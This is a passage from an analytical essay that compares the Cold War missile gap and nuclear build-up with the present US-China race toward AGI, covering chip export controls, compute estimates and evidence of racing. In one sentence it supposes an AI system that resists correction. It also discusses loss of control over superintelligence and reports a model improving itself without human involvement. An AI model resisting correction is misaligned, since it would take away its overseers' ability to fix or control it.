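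By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only one, the Soviet test range. CIA analysts estimated from American experience that building a large missile force would take up to 500,000 construction workers, and they had seen no sign of construction on that scale. The Air Force replied that the search was missing the evidence.

A search for a German bomb could easily have missed a few physicists in a laboratory, but it would have been much less likely to miss half a million builders. Army intelligence officers made a similar argument in a footnote to the August 1960 National Intelligence Estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*. They warned that rejecting negative evidence as insufficient would lead to "unrealistic over-estimation". They did not persuade their colleagues. For mid-1963, the Army and Navy favoured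 a forecast of 200 Soviet launchers, the director of the CIA 400 and the Air Force 700.

High forecasts were useful to several parties. The Air Force wanted more missiles and bombers. Senator John F. Kennedy attacked the government over the missile gap in his 1958 Senate campaign, according to the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, and again in his 1960 presidential campaign. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power.

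This doesn't prove that anyone in Washington was lying. In the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, Greg Thielmann, a former State Department intelligence official, finds it hard to reach a firm conclusion about their motives. Kennedy's figures came from estimates that the intelligence agencies later cut. But he also had access to more cautious estimates, and Day's *Of myths and missiles* rejects the popular story that officials kept Kennedy uninformed until he took office.

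On 1 May 1960 an American U-2 spy plane set out to photograph suspected missile sites at Plesetsk and Yur'ya. Its photographs might have ended the argument over the missile gap, but Soviet forces shot it down, and the United States stopped flying over the Soviet Union. In August a satellite in the secret CORONA programme brought back the first usable photographs from orbit. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told them that the missile gap was a hoax and that the Soviet ICBM force hardly existed. By September analysts had identified two launch complexes in satellite photographs taken in June and July.

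On 21 September 1961 the agencies issued a new National Intelligence Estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). It contained "a sharp downward revision" of the number of Soviet launchers, to between 10 and 25. This was still too high, but the forecast of 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963 proved about right. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented, maintaining that the Soviet Union had had about 50 in mid-1961.

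Thielmann points out that the United States had deployed at least as many ICBMs as the Soviet Union throughout the supposed missile gap. The American build-up continued after the correction, and the warhead stockpile grew from 25,540 in 1962 to a peak in 1967. Fear of a gap was only one reason for that growth, so it is hard to say how much smaller the arsenal would have been if the forecasts had been accurate.

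### Accidents and late safety devices

The new weapons were also dangerous to the countries that owned them. In November 1955 a Soviet bomber took off to drop a test version of a hydrogen bomb, but clouds hid the target. *Sakharov's turning point* (2014) reports that controllers ordered the plane to land with the armed bomb still on board, at an airfield that had since iced over. People on the ground feared that a crash could set off a nuclear explosion and destroy the airfield and a nearby town. Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet weapons programme, drove out to the airfield. The plane landed safely, and the test went ahead two days later.

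The United States also had narrow escapes. In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell to the ground without exploding.

Some important safeguards arrived only after the build-up was well under way. The United States began fitting permissive action links, which are locks that hinder unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon, in the early 1960s, when it already had more than 20,000 warheads. The locks could not have helped the Soviet crew, whose problem was an accident. But they could still do some good despite coming late, because a stored warhead does nothing while engineers improve it. Developers might not be able to add safeguards late to an AI system that resisted correction.

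### Nuclear weapons and AI compared

The General Advisory Committee knew of no nonmilitary use for the hydrogen bomb, so a country that gave it up would have given up no civilian benefit. The same AI system may write software, help to design a drug and look for weaknesses in an enemy's computer network. A state that holds back from AI may therefore lose income and medical progress as well as military power, which makes restraint harder.

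Nuclear weapons were a government project from the start. Truman could decide in seven minutes whether to develop the hydrogen bomb because the programme belonged to the state. No president can start or stop the leading American AI projects as easily, because private companies own them. But private interests did affect the nuclear race. Thielmann notes that the government often asks companies to assess foreign threats that they could win contracts to counter. AI companies that advise governments about foreign rivals are in much the same position.

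AI capabilities are much harder to assess than missile numbers. Even though missiles stand on large concrete pads, the United States misjudged how many the Soviet Union had for about four years, until it had satellites. Fermi and Rabi could also rely on a hydrogen bomb needing a test explosion. But a company can train and test an AI system inside a building, and a photograph of the building won't show how capable the system is. Rendall and colleagues describe existing assessments of AI capability as imprecise and often wrong. They do see less secrecy so far than in the nuclear race, which may make large mistakes less likely.

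Nuclear weapons have spread slowly because their materials are difficult to make. More than eighty years after the first test, only nine countries have the bomb. Soviet spies obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and produce the plutonium. A trained AI model, by contrast, is a computer file, so a thief who copies it has the finished product, although running it at scale still takes many chips. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects aimed at artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. They expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

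A small nuclear arsenal can deter a larger one as long as enough of it would survive an attack. In September 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had no more than 25 ICBM launchers, but still considered them a grave threat to a number of American cities. Kristensen and colleagues observe that today only the United States and Russia see a need for more than a few hundred warheads. If a lead in AI brought a decisive advantage, the country in second place might have no such protection, but whether AI could overcome a nuclear deterrent is disputed.

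Accidents differ in who they harm. The Soviet bomber threatened an airfield and a town in the Soviet Union, so Soviet leaders had strong reason to be careful. A nuclear war could kill people in countries that took no part in it, but someone has to launch the first weapon. Many AI accidents would also be local. But if people lost control of a superintelligent system, the harm would reach countries that had built no such system, and the country responsible would bear only part of it.

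### Whether the analogy misleads

Paul Scharre, an American analyst of military technology, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that even the military rivalry in AI was not an arms race, because armed forces were not spending enough on it. He compared AI to general-purpose technologies such as electricity. He still worried that fear of falling behind would push militaries to use systems they had not tested properly.

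Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, made a different objection in *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (2023). In a classic arms race, a side that builds fast enough can hope to win. In AI the winner might be the AI itself, so hurrying could be a mistake even for a country that cares only about its own interests. Grace compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. They might all get across by walking carefully, but anyone who runs could break the ice for everyone, including themselves. Whether it makes sense to hurry depends on how much safer a slower pace would be, how bad it would be to come second, and how the others would react.

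A 2026 essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, starts from the same danger but predicts that countries will race anyway. It argues that nuclear deterrence held because a nuclear war would have been irrational for both sides, whereas the first country to reach AGI would gain near-total supremacy. The essay therefore places Washington and Beijing in a "suicide region", where each knows that the technology is unsafe but is more afraid of the other getting it first. Since everyone shares the risk but only the winner gains supremacy, the essay concludes that "the rational move is to ignore the risk".

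That conclusion is too strong, because a country that takes a shared risk is still exposed to it. Suppose a rival's project on its own has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, and joining the race would raise the chance to 30%. The country faces the 20% risk whether or not it joins, so its government has to decide whether the chance of winning is worth the additional ten percentage points. It could rationally ignore the danger only if joining added nothing to it, or if defeat were as bad as catastrophe.

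The essay is more convincing as a prediction of how officials might behave. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind.

Rendall and colleagues find the nuclear comparison useful but incomplete. They see three dangers in an AI race. Being overtaken by a rival and stumbling into war are familiar from earlier arms races, but loss of control is new. They also worry that a run of well-behaved AI systems could make governments complacent, just as decades without a nuclear war have led them to behave as if deterrence will always work.

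The missile gap, the mistaken American belief that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, may be the most useful part of the comparison because its lesson applies even if AI does not resemble a weapon. Such a mistake requires only a rival whose progress is hard to see and people at home who benefit from a high estimate of it. Both conditions exist in AI, which has no equivalent of the satellite photographs that settled the argument over Soviet missiles in 1961.

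The Cold War also offers a precedent for helping a rival to be safe. The United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which are locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, since it had nothing to gain from an unauthorized Soviet launch. Rendall and colleagues argue that no state wants its rivals to lose control of superintelligence either, so each has a reason to share what it learns about alignment. Sharing may be harder with AI, because a method that gets an AI system to do what its developers want could also make it more useful to a rival's army, whereas a lock does not make a warhead more powerful.

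## How military rivalry over AI became a race to build it first

In 2014 and 2015, the American defence officials who first planned around AI hoped for a temporary advantage in conventional war. By 2024, a commission that advises Congress wanted the United States to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) before China did. Between those dates, AI systems had become general enough to be useful to both armies and companies, and more people in Washington had come to believe that whoever built the most advanced systems first would gain a lasting advantage.

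### One military technology among others

In November 2014 Chuck Hagel, then US Secretary of Defense, announced a programme of investment in new military technology, which the Pentagon called the Third Offset Strategy. Offsetting means using better technology to counter an opponent's larger forces instead of matching their size. The United States had done this against the Soviet Union twice, with battlefield nuclear weapons in the 1950s and with precision-guided weapons from the 1970s. In *A New Era for the Defense Department*, Hagel (2014) warned that Russia and China were investing heavily in ways to reduce the American military advantage, and he wanted to "sustain and advance America's military dominance for the 21st century".

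Hagel did not mention AI in that article. He came closer in the speech that launched the programme. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he named robotics and autonomous systems alongside miniaturization, "big data" and advanced manufacturing.

Robert Work, the deputy secretary who ran the programme, gave AI a larger part in it. In a public conversation a year later, reproduced in the Department of Defense's *Reagan Defense Forum*, he recalled that a panel of defence scientists had told the Pentagon they believed, but could not prove, that AI and autonomy had reached an inflection point. Work wanted software that could respond to missiles and cyberattacks faster than people can, and machines that would help commanders make better decisions. He called the lead "a temporal advantage" that he did not expect to last for decades, and he did not mind rivals following quickly as long as they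 stayed behind. This was an ordinary arms race, with no point at which one side would have won.

Work said he wanted to deter Russia and China from ever starting a conventional war. He also said he judged other great powers by their capabilities, not their intentions. That is a sensible rule for a planner, but a Chinese planner who followed it would count American robots as a threat whatever Work intended, and two planners who follow it are enough to create a security dilemma.

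In April 2017 Work signed the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), the memorandum that created Project Maven. American drones were recording more video than analysts could watch, and the project would use machine learning to pick out objects in it. The department listed 38 classes of object as the immediate focus, chosen especially for the fight against Islamic State. Yet Work justified the project by the need to "maintain advantages over increasingly capable adversaries and competitors". Islamic State was not a competitor in AI, so the reason for hurrying was rivalry with others.

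The Pentagon needed technology companies to do this. Hagel had already noted that it no longer had exclusive access to the most advanced technology, and Work thought his strategy would fail without Silicon Valley's help. Google supplied software for Maven, but thousands of its employees protested, and in 2018 the company decided not to renew the contract.

Three months after Work's memorandum, China's State Council issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which covered far more than weapons. The plan aimed to "build China's first-mover advantage" in AI (DigiChina's *Full Translation*, 2017). It set targets for three dates, including a minimum size for the AI industry at each.

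| Date | China's standing in AI | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | 150 billion yuan | 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies | 400 billion yuan | 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | The world's primary AI innovation centre | 1 trillion yuan | 10 trillion yuan |

Much of the plan concerns economic growth and public services. The planners hoped that AI would help China cope with an ageing population, and they left companies to choose which technologies to pursue. But they also wanted civilian and military researchers to share results with each other, and they listed national defence among AI's uses. They acted partly because the major developed countries had already made AI a national strategy. Hagel had likewise pointed to Chinese investment as a reason to act. Richardson's constants k and l measure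 this kind of reaction, although neither government was responding only to the other.

In the Chinese plan, "first-mover advantage" meant a leading position in an industry by 2030, and the planners did not name any single invention that would decide who led. Vladimir Putin made a grander claim that September, when he told Russian students that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world".

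### One model for many jobs

Project Maven's software could find vehicles in drone footage, but it couldn't translate a document or write a program. Those tasks required separate systems trained on different data. While AI was this specialized, a government could buy military AI much as it bought radar, and civilian products had limited military value.

Around 2020, developers began to find that a single large model trained on enormous amounts of text could translate, summarize, answer questions and write software with little or no further training. A company that improved such a model for its customers could therefore make it more useful to an army without intending to.

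Companies and armed forces also moved closer together. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found in 2021 that most of the Chinese army's suppliers of AI equipment were private technology companies founded after 2010. In January 2024, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, removed its blanket ban on military uses.

General-purpose models make the security dilemma worse because an outsider can't tell a commercial project from a military one. The same data centre may be used to answer students' questions and to analyse intelligence reports. Officials therefore have reason to judge a rival's military potential by the general ability of its best models, which makes a chatbot company a matter of national security even if it has never had a military customer.

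Researchers had also found that models improved fairly predictably when developers used more computing power to train them. Good ideas and skilled people still mattered, but a government could do little to keep them from crossing a border, while it could block exports of the specialized chips that provided the computing power.

### The chip export controls

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for exporting the most advanced AI chips, and much of the equipment used to make them, to China. Its official reasons were that China would use the chips to design weapons and to speed up military decisions.

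Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had described a broader change of aim. For years the United States had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but for advanced chips Sullivan now wanted "as large of a lead as possible". Under that standard, rivals who followed quickly were a problem, though Work had been satisfied with them.

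Chips were a good target because few companies could make the best ones. Nvidia designed them in California and TSMC manufactured them in Taiwan, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML could build. Every stage used American technology, which gave the US government a legal basis for applying its rules to foreign factories.

The first version of the rule covered only chips that both calculated very fast and exchanged data with other chips very fast. Nvidia slowed the data exchange on its chips and kept selling to China until the Commerce Department closed the gap in October 2023. The company then designed a weaker chip, the H20. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April 2025, reversed that decision in July, and has since allowed some sales of the more powerful H200.

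In Richardson's equations, a country responds to its rival's arms by building more of its own, but the export controls changed the rival's equation. They made computing power more expensive for China, which acts like an increase in b, the fatigue constant, and slows the build-up. They probably also increased China's grievance, h, which speeds it up. The 2017 plan had already listed high-end chips among China's weaknesses, and the controls gave Chinese companies a strong reason to buy from Huawei, the country's largest developer of AI chips.

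Export controls on chips also made it harder to separate the military contest from the economic one. Hospitals, carmakers and armies all use the same chips, so a rule written for military reasons could look to the Chinese government like an attempt to hold back the country's whole economy.

### AGI becomes the prize

Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead didn't specify what the lead was for. For the AI companies, the answer was AGI, which OpenAI and Google DeepMind had been working towards for years. People outside the field began to take that goal seriously after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

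In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner (2024) expected superintelligence to give its owner "a decisive economic and military advantage". His expectation depends on AI speeding up AI research. He wrote that the survival of the free world would be at stake, and he predicted that the American government would be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He also founded an investment firm focused on AGI, so he stood to gain if others shared his view of its importance.

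A prize like this would turn an arms race into a race to be first, in which even a short delay could cost everything.

That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended in its annual report that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first of the report's 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk. The commissioners expected AGI to "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the military, told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power.

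The commission offered little evidence that China was making a comparable effort. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes a description of the two countries as "neck and neck", but that description covers critical technologies in general, with the lead changing from one to another. The Manhattan Project also did most of its work after Germany had given up on a bomb, which makes it an awkward model for anyone who wants to be sure there is a rival.

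Two months later, many Americans thought they had seen the rival in DeepSeek, a Chinese company. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best on tests of mathematics and programming. It had trained R1's underlying model on about 2,000 of the slowed-down chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule. A week after the release, Nvidia's stock market value fell by almost $600 billion in a day. President Trump called DeepSeek "a wake-up call" and told American industry to concentrate on "competing to win".

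Some people thought R1 proved that the export controls had failed, and others thought the controls had been too loose and needed more time. Almost nobody in Washington took R1 as a reason to slow down. Axios (2025) described broad support in both parties for outcompeting China, at a time when neither Congress nor the new administration wanted to regulate AI much. The same commission was still urging lawmakers to fund its AGI project.

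In July 2025 the White House published its own strategy, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. Its stated goal was "global dominance in artificial intelligence", and its introduction compared the contest to the space race. The measures included loosening regulation, speeding up permits for data centres, and selling American chips and models to allied countries as a package. The reasoning was that the country with the most users and suppliers would set the world's technical standards. The plan also had military sections, but most of it would have made sense even without the prospect of AGI.

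On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. He wrote in a post, included in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026), that its job is to make sure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Trump had been trying to rename AI as a whole "super intelligence", the Associated Press explained in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), so the task force's name does not necessarily mean that the government had adopted Aschenbrenner's goal.

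Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the group, which also includes the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. Trump also told the group to protect Americans' interests, a week after announcing that AI companies had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) pointed out that Trump had not explained what powers the group would have.

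### Three goals under one name

Officials now use "the AI race" for at least three goals. One is to have better military systems than the other side. Another is to spread AI through the economy and sell it abroad. A third, which most worries people who study loss of control, is to reach AGI or superintelligence first.

An advantage in military systems is real but temporary, and turning a technology into a working force takes a long time. Work gave the example of the previous offset strategy, in which the United States began its programme of guided weapons in 1975, but only a small part of its forces could use them by the Gulf War fifteen years later. Similarly, a country could have the world's best AI model while its army hardly uses it.

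Competition over economic adoption has no finish line, and a country that comes second still gets to use the technology, even if it sells fewer chips and has less say over standards. The State Council's 2017 plan and most of the White House's 2025 plan are about this kind of competition, despite their language about first movers and races.

Only the contest to build AGI is fully a race to be first, and only if getting there first brings an advantage that a rival can't undo. Aschenbrenner and the commission had this goal in mind.

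People often use evidence about one goal to support claims about another. A Chinese target for the size of the AI industry is weak evidence that China is trying to build superintelligence. Nor does a well-run American drone programme mean that the United States would be safe if another country built AGI first. It is hard to know how often officials conflate these goals by accident and how often they do so because the most alarming version is the most persuasive.

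Policies that serve one goal can harm another. Selling Nvidia chips to China earns money for an American company and keeps Chinese programmers using American technology, which helps the United States compete for markets. But it also gives Chinese laboratories the computing power they would need to reach AGI. Much of Washington's wavering over the H20 and H200 chips makes sense as a disagreement about which race the United States is in.

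### Where the two countries stood in late 2026

In late 2026, the most capable publicly available models come from American companies. The best Chinese models are some months behind, and China is much further behind in computing power.

The clearest comparison is between Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, and SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Tennessee. Horinger is one of the largest in China, and Colossus 2 is the largest in the world. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, a study for the research institute Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated Horinger's capacity, mainly from satellite photographs. They counted the cooling units, which AI chips need because they give off a lot of heat, and calculated how much heat these units could remove to estimate how much power the computers inside could use. They left out one group of buildings because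 it had too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. Coloured smears in the photographs showed which fans were turning, and therefore which buildings were in use. Cottier and Bye used Huawei's sales over time to infer which chips were probably inside.

Cottier and Bye concluded that about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips were running at Horinger, along with 8,000 of an older model. They measure computing power in units of one H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. A 910C is worth about 0.76 of an H100, and Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 are worth about 2.5. Horinger therefore has the computing power of roughly 81,000 H100s, about 7% of Colossus 2's 1.1 million or so. Cottier and Bye are 90% confident that Horinger's true figure lies between 36,000 and 141,000, but even the top of that range would be only about an eighth of Colossus 2's total.

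The gap amounts to about 27 months of growth. Epoch AI found that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and a factor of 14 is a little under four doublings. The record in August 2024 was about 80,000 H100s, at a Google site, almost exactly what Horinger has now. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 in early 2028, by which time the record will probably have risen again.

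Comparing one data centre from each country doesn't show their total computing power, since China might have spread its chips over many smaller sites. Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese hubs and found only two data centres likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. They also estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. If each counts as 0.76 of an H100, together they equal about 690,000 H100s, roughly three-fifths of Colossus 2 alone. China's total is higher because its companies also own Nvidia chips and chips from other Chinese makers, and some rent computers abroad.

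Future production looks even more lopsided. Each AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, a fast kind of memory that sits beside the processor, and China can make little of it. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, the computing power Nvidia gets from each gigabyte grows from nearly 3 times Huawei's to 9 times. Multiplying these ratios gives Nvidia's lead in total computing power produced, which falls from about 200-fold to about 100-fold. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, similarly calculated that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many chips by 2027, it would not reach half of Nvidia's output.

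China's plans are still ambitious. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes a site that would use Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT. Epoch AI's projections for Horinger imply that each of these chips has about half the computing power of an H100, so DeepSeek would be adding roughly as much computing power as Horinger has.

China also has plenty of electricity. In August 2026 the energy company Envision opened a campus at Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, with a planned capacity of two gigawatts when finished, according to a Chinese state media report, Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026). By comparison, Horinger's computers draw about 0.17 gigawatts. But the extra power is of little use without chips.

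Chinese laboratories have kept up much better in models than in chips, partly because methods spread through published papers and openly released models. Training one good model also takes far less computing power than running it for hundreds of millions of people or testing thousands of research ideas. If AI systems come to do most AI research, the number of chips to run them on could matter more than it does now, and the gap in models might widen.

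The gap in chips depends on American export decisions as well as Chinese engineering. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so three million of them would provide more than two and a half times the computing power of Colossus 2.

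## Whether the United States and China are in fact racing

Whether the United States and China are racing depends on what each government is trying to achieve. China could be racing despite its shortage of chips, because a country can race hard and still be far behind. The American lead doesn't prove that the United States is trying to reach AGI before China, since its companies might be ahead simply because they want customers. Much of the American case for hurrying depends on the assumption that China is already hurrying.

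### Signs of a race

A state is racing to AGI if it is willing to make real sacrifices to get there before a rival. Five kinds of evidence could show this, though each can also have a more ordinary explanation.

| Test | What a racing state would do | A more ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stated aims | Name AGI as a national goal and a rival to beat | Leaders use talk of a race to win votes or budgets |
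| Concentrated spending | Pool money, chips and researchers in a few projects | Companies build data centres to serve customers |
| Secrecy | Classify research and restrict researchers' travel | Companies protect trade secrets |
| Control of technology | Keep chips, models and methods from the rival | The government wants to slow the rival's army or protect an industry |
| Accepting risk | Drop safety rules to save time | Officials doubt that the risk is real |

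The best evidence that a state is racing is something that a racing state would do and other states would not. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that China is racing, and then a Chinese company releases an excellent model. If such a release is 90% likely in a racing country and 80% likely in one whose companies only want customers, the chance rises to just 33%. But suppose a racing state has a 50% chance of pooling the country's best chips in a single AGI project, and any other state has a 2% chance. The analyst should then move from 30% to 91% if the Chinese government starts such a project, and to 18% if it does not.

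These figures are only illustrative, and the last one assumes that an outsider would notice the project. Satellite images can reveal a huge data centre but not a plan to take over companies' chips in a crisis.

### American aims and American chip sales

American politicians of both parties talk about a race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz, who said that "America has to beat China in the AI race", and the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell, who said "we want to win against China".

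American officials who talk about a race do not all have AGI in mind. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, important members of the Biden administration came to fear that AGI would arrive soon and give lasting dominance to whoever got there first. Trump's officials disagree among themselves. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack".

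Spending is enormous, but most of it comes from companies. In Ryan Hass's Brookings Institution podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), the China specialist Kyle Chan cited estimates that American data centres and other computing infrastructure would cost a trillion dollars or more in 2027. By comparison, the Pentagon's budget request for AI in 2024 was $1.8 billion. The companies are certainly racing each other, but it is harder to tell whether they are also racing China on their government's behalf.

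The best evidence that the American government was racing is its 2022 export controls, but it later allowed chip sales to China, which is the best evidence that it has not raced consistently. An official who believed that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the world should not want to sell America's main rival the chips to build it. Yet the Trump administration published its *Winning the Race* plan in the same month that it agreed to resume H20 sales. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes the anger of Washington's national security experts.

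The chip sales make more sense if the United States is competing for market share. Sacks argued that it is better to have Chinese AI running on American chips than to give China a reason to make its own. Nvidia argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world, though it also earns money from every sale. Whatever the motives, Washington has not been willing to give up much to reach AGI first. This is weak evidence of restraint, because the government may not believe that reaching AGI first would decide the competition, in which case it isn't holding back.

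The administration's approach to risk is closer to that of a racing state. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the first day of his new term, and Sacks later cited DeepSeek's R1 as proof that Trump had been right to do so. When people called for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump replied that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to the Associated Press' *China rejects Anthropic CEO’s call to curb its AI development* (2026). But the administration might have deregulated AI even without China. R. David Edelman, a former White House official who appeared on the same podcast as Chan, thinks that in the United States the race is more a justification for policies than the reason for them.

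### What China says it wants

Transformer points out that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national plan for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The plan is mainly about spreading AI through existing industries. China's 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, does commit the country to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but the wording is cautious for a supposed national priority. The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests broad usefulness more than a particular level of capability.

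China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, reported in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent. The two writers saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project.

Chinese officials regularly reject the idea of a race. On 5 June 2026 a reporter asked Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, about Western claims of a Chinese-American contest for supremacy. Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026) quotes Mao in English as saying that AI should not be "dominated by contest and rivalry". The Chinese version, in 新京报's (Beijing News') *全球人工智能竞赛进入“中美争霸”？* (2026), differs slightly in emphasis, with Mao saying that AI should not slide (滑向) into competition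 and confrontation. *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026) reported that Xie Feng, the ambassador in Washington, called that September for "guardrails and brakes, rather than engaging in an arms race".

Chinese diplomats' calls for cooperation are weak evidence that China is not racing. A country in second place gains if the leader slows down or shares its technology, so the diplomats would probably call for cooperation either way. Official plans are better evidence, because ministries and local governments use them to decide what to fund.

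Other Chinese commentators sound more competitive. Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, told a conference in Malaysia that "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", according to *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026). Gao was saying that China wants to stop others from winning, which is different from wanting to win itself. In practice the two can look alike, because a country that refuses to fall behind has to move about as fast as the leader.

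Chinese scientists also disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who directs a Beijing institute devoted to general AI, doubts that ever larger language models will lead to it. Zhu and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, both think that AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world. If they are right, a shortage of chips matters less and a strong robotics industry matters more. Their view also suits a country with many factories and too few chips, so it may partly reflect those conditions.

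Chinese companies give away many of their best models, which is roughly the opposite of the secrecy the test predicts. But the Chinese authorities have reportedly warned leading AI researchers not to travel to the United States, in case they were detained or pressed for confidential information. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lists that warning among the signs that both governments are becoming more interested in advanced AI.

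China regulates AI more than the United States does, and the head of its Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system for managing AI risks. But China might still not slow down. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, expected Beijing to tell Washington that the United States was free to slow down its own AI systems if it feared losing control of them.

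### Signs that China is racing after all

The most direct evidence that someone in China wants superintelligence comes from Alibaba, one of the country's largest technology companies. In September 2026 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, described recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself, as the path to superintelligence. Alibaba plans to expand its later Qwen models to 5 to 10 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. One aim is to move "toward ASI" (向ASI迈进), or artificial superintelligence, according to Li Xinma (李信马, 2026) in *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事*.

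Alibaba also reported a first result, in which its Qwen3.8-Max model spent more than a month designing experiments, preparing training data and diagnosing its own errors without human involvement. After 33 rounds, and with help from other training techniques, its score on an independent index rose from 40 to 45. The model also worked alone for more than 60 hours on part of a chip design and reduced its area by 42%. An intelligence explosion would require each round of improvement to speed up the next, and a five-point gain does not show that. Still, Alibaba is deliberately working on the feedback loop that makes people think the AI race has a finish line.

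Alibaba wants more than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032, according to its press release in LiveNews.co.nz's *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (2026). That is over 100 times the power that the computers at Huawei's Horinger site draw. But in the same announcement Wu talked about turning intelligence into "a commodity supplied at scale". Alibaba sells computing, so one would expect it to plan more data centres with or without a race to AGI.

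Chinese state support is also large. Amadori and colleagues cite a Bank of China announcement of 1 trillion yuan, or roughly $140 billion, for AI and robotics. This is much less than the trillion dollars that Chan expects Americans to spend in one year, and money for factory robots would not necessarily bring AGI closer. Transformer found no concerted government effort to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state project would need.

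Chinese laboratories have released strong models in quick succession since DeepSeek's R1, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 and Qwen3.8-Max that September. These releases show that the laboratories can stay close to the frontier, but companies competing for customers would release models just as quickly. The same month, American security agencies also accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Distillation is a good way to catch up with a leading developer, but it is hard to use it to pull ahead.

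If Sam Altman's ambitions for OpenAI count as evidence that American companies are racing to superintelligence, Wu's ambitions should count as evidence that Alibaba is too. Neither man's ambitions prove what his government wants, but the Chinese government has more power over its companies, so it could turn a private project into a national one faster than Washington could.

### Who built the race narrative

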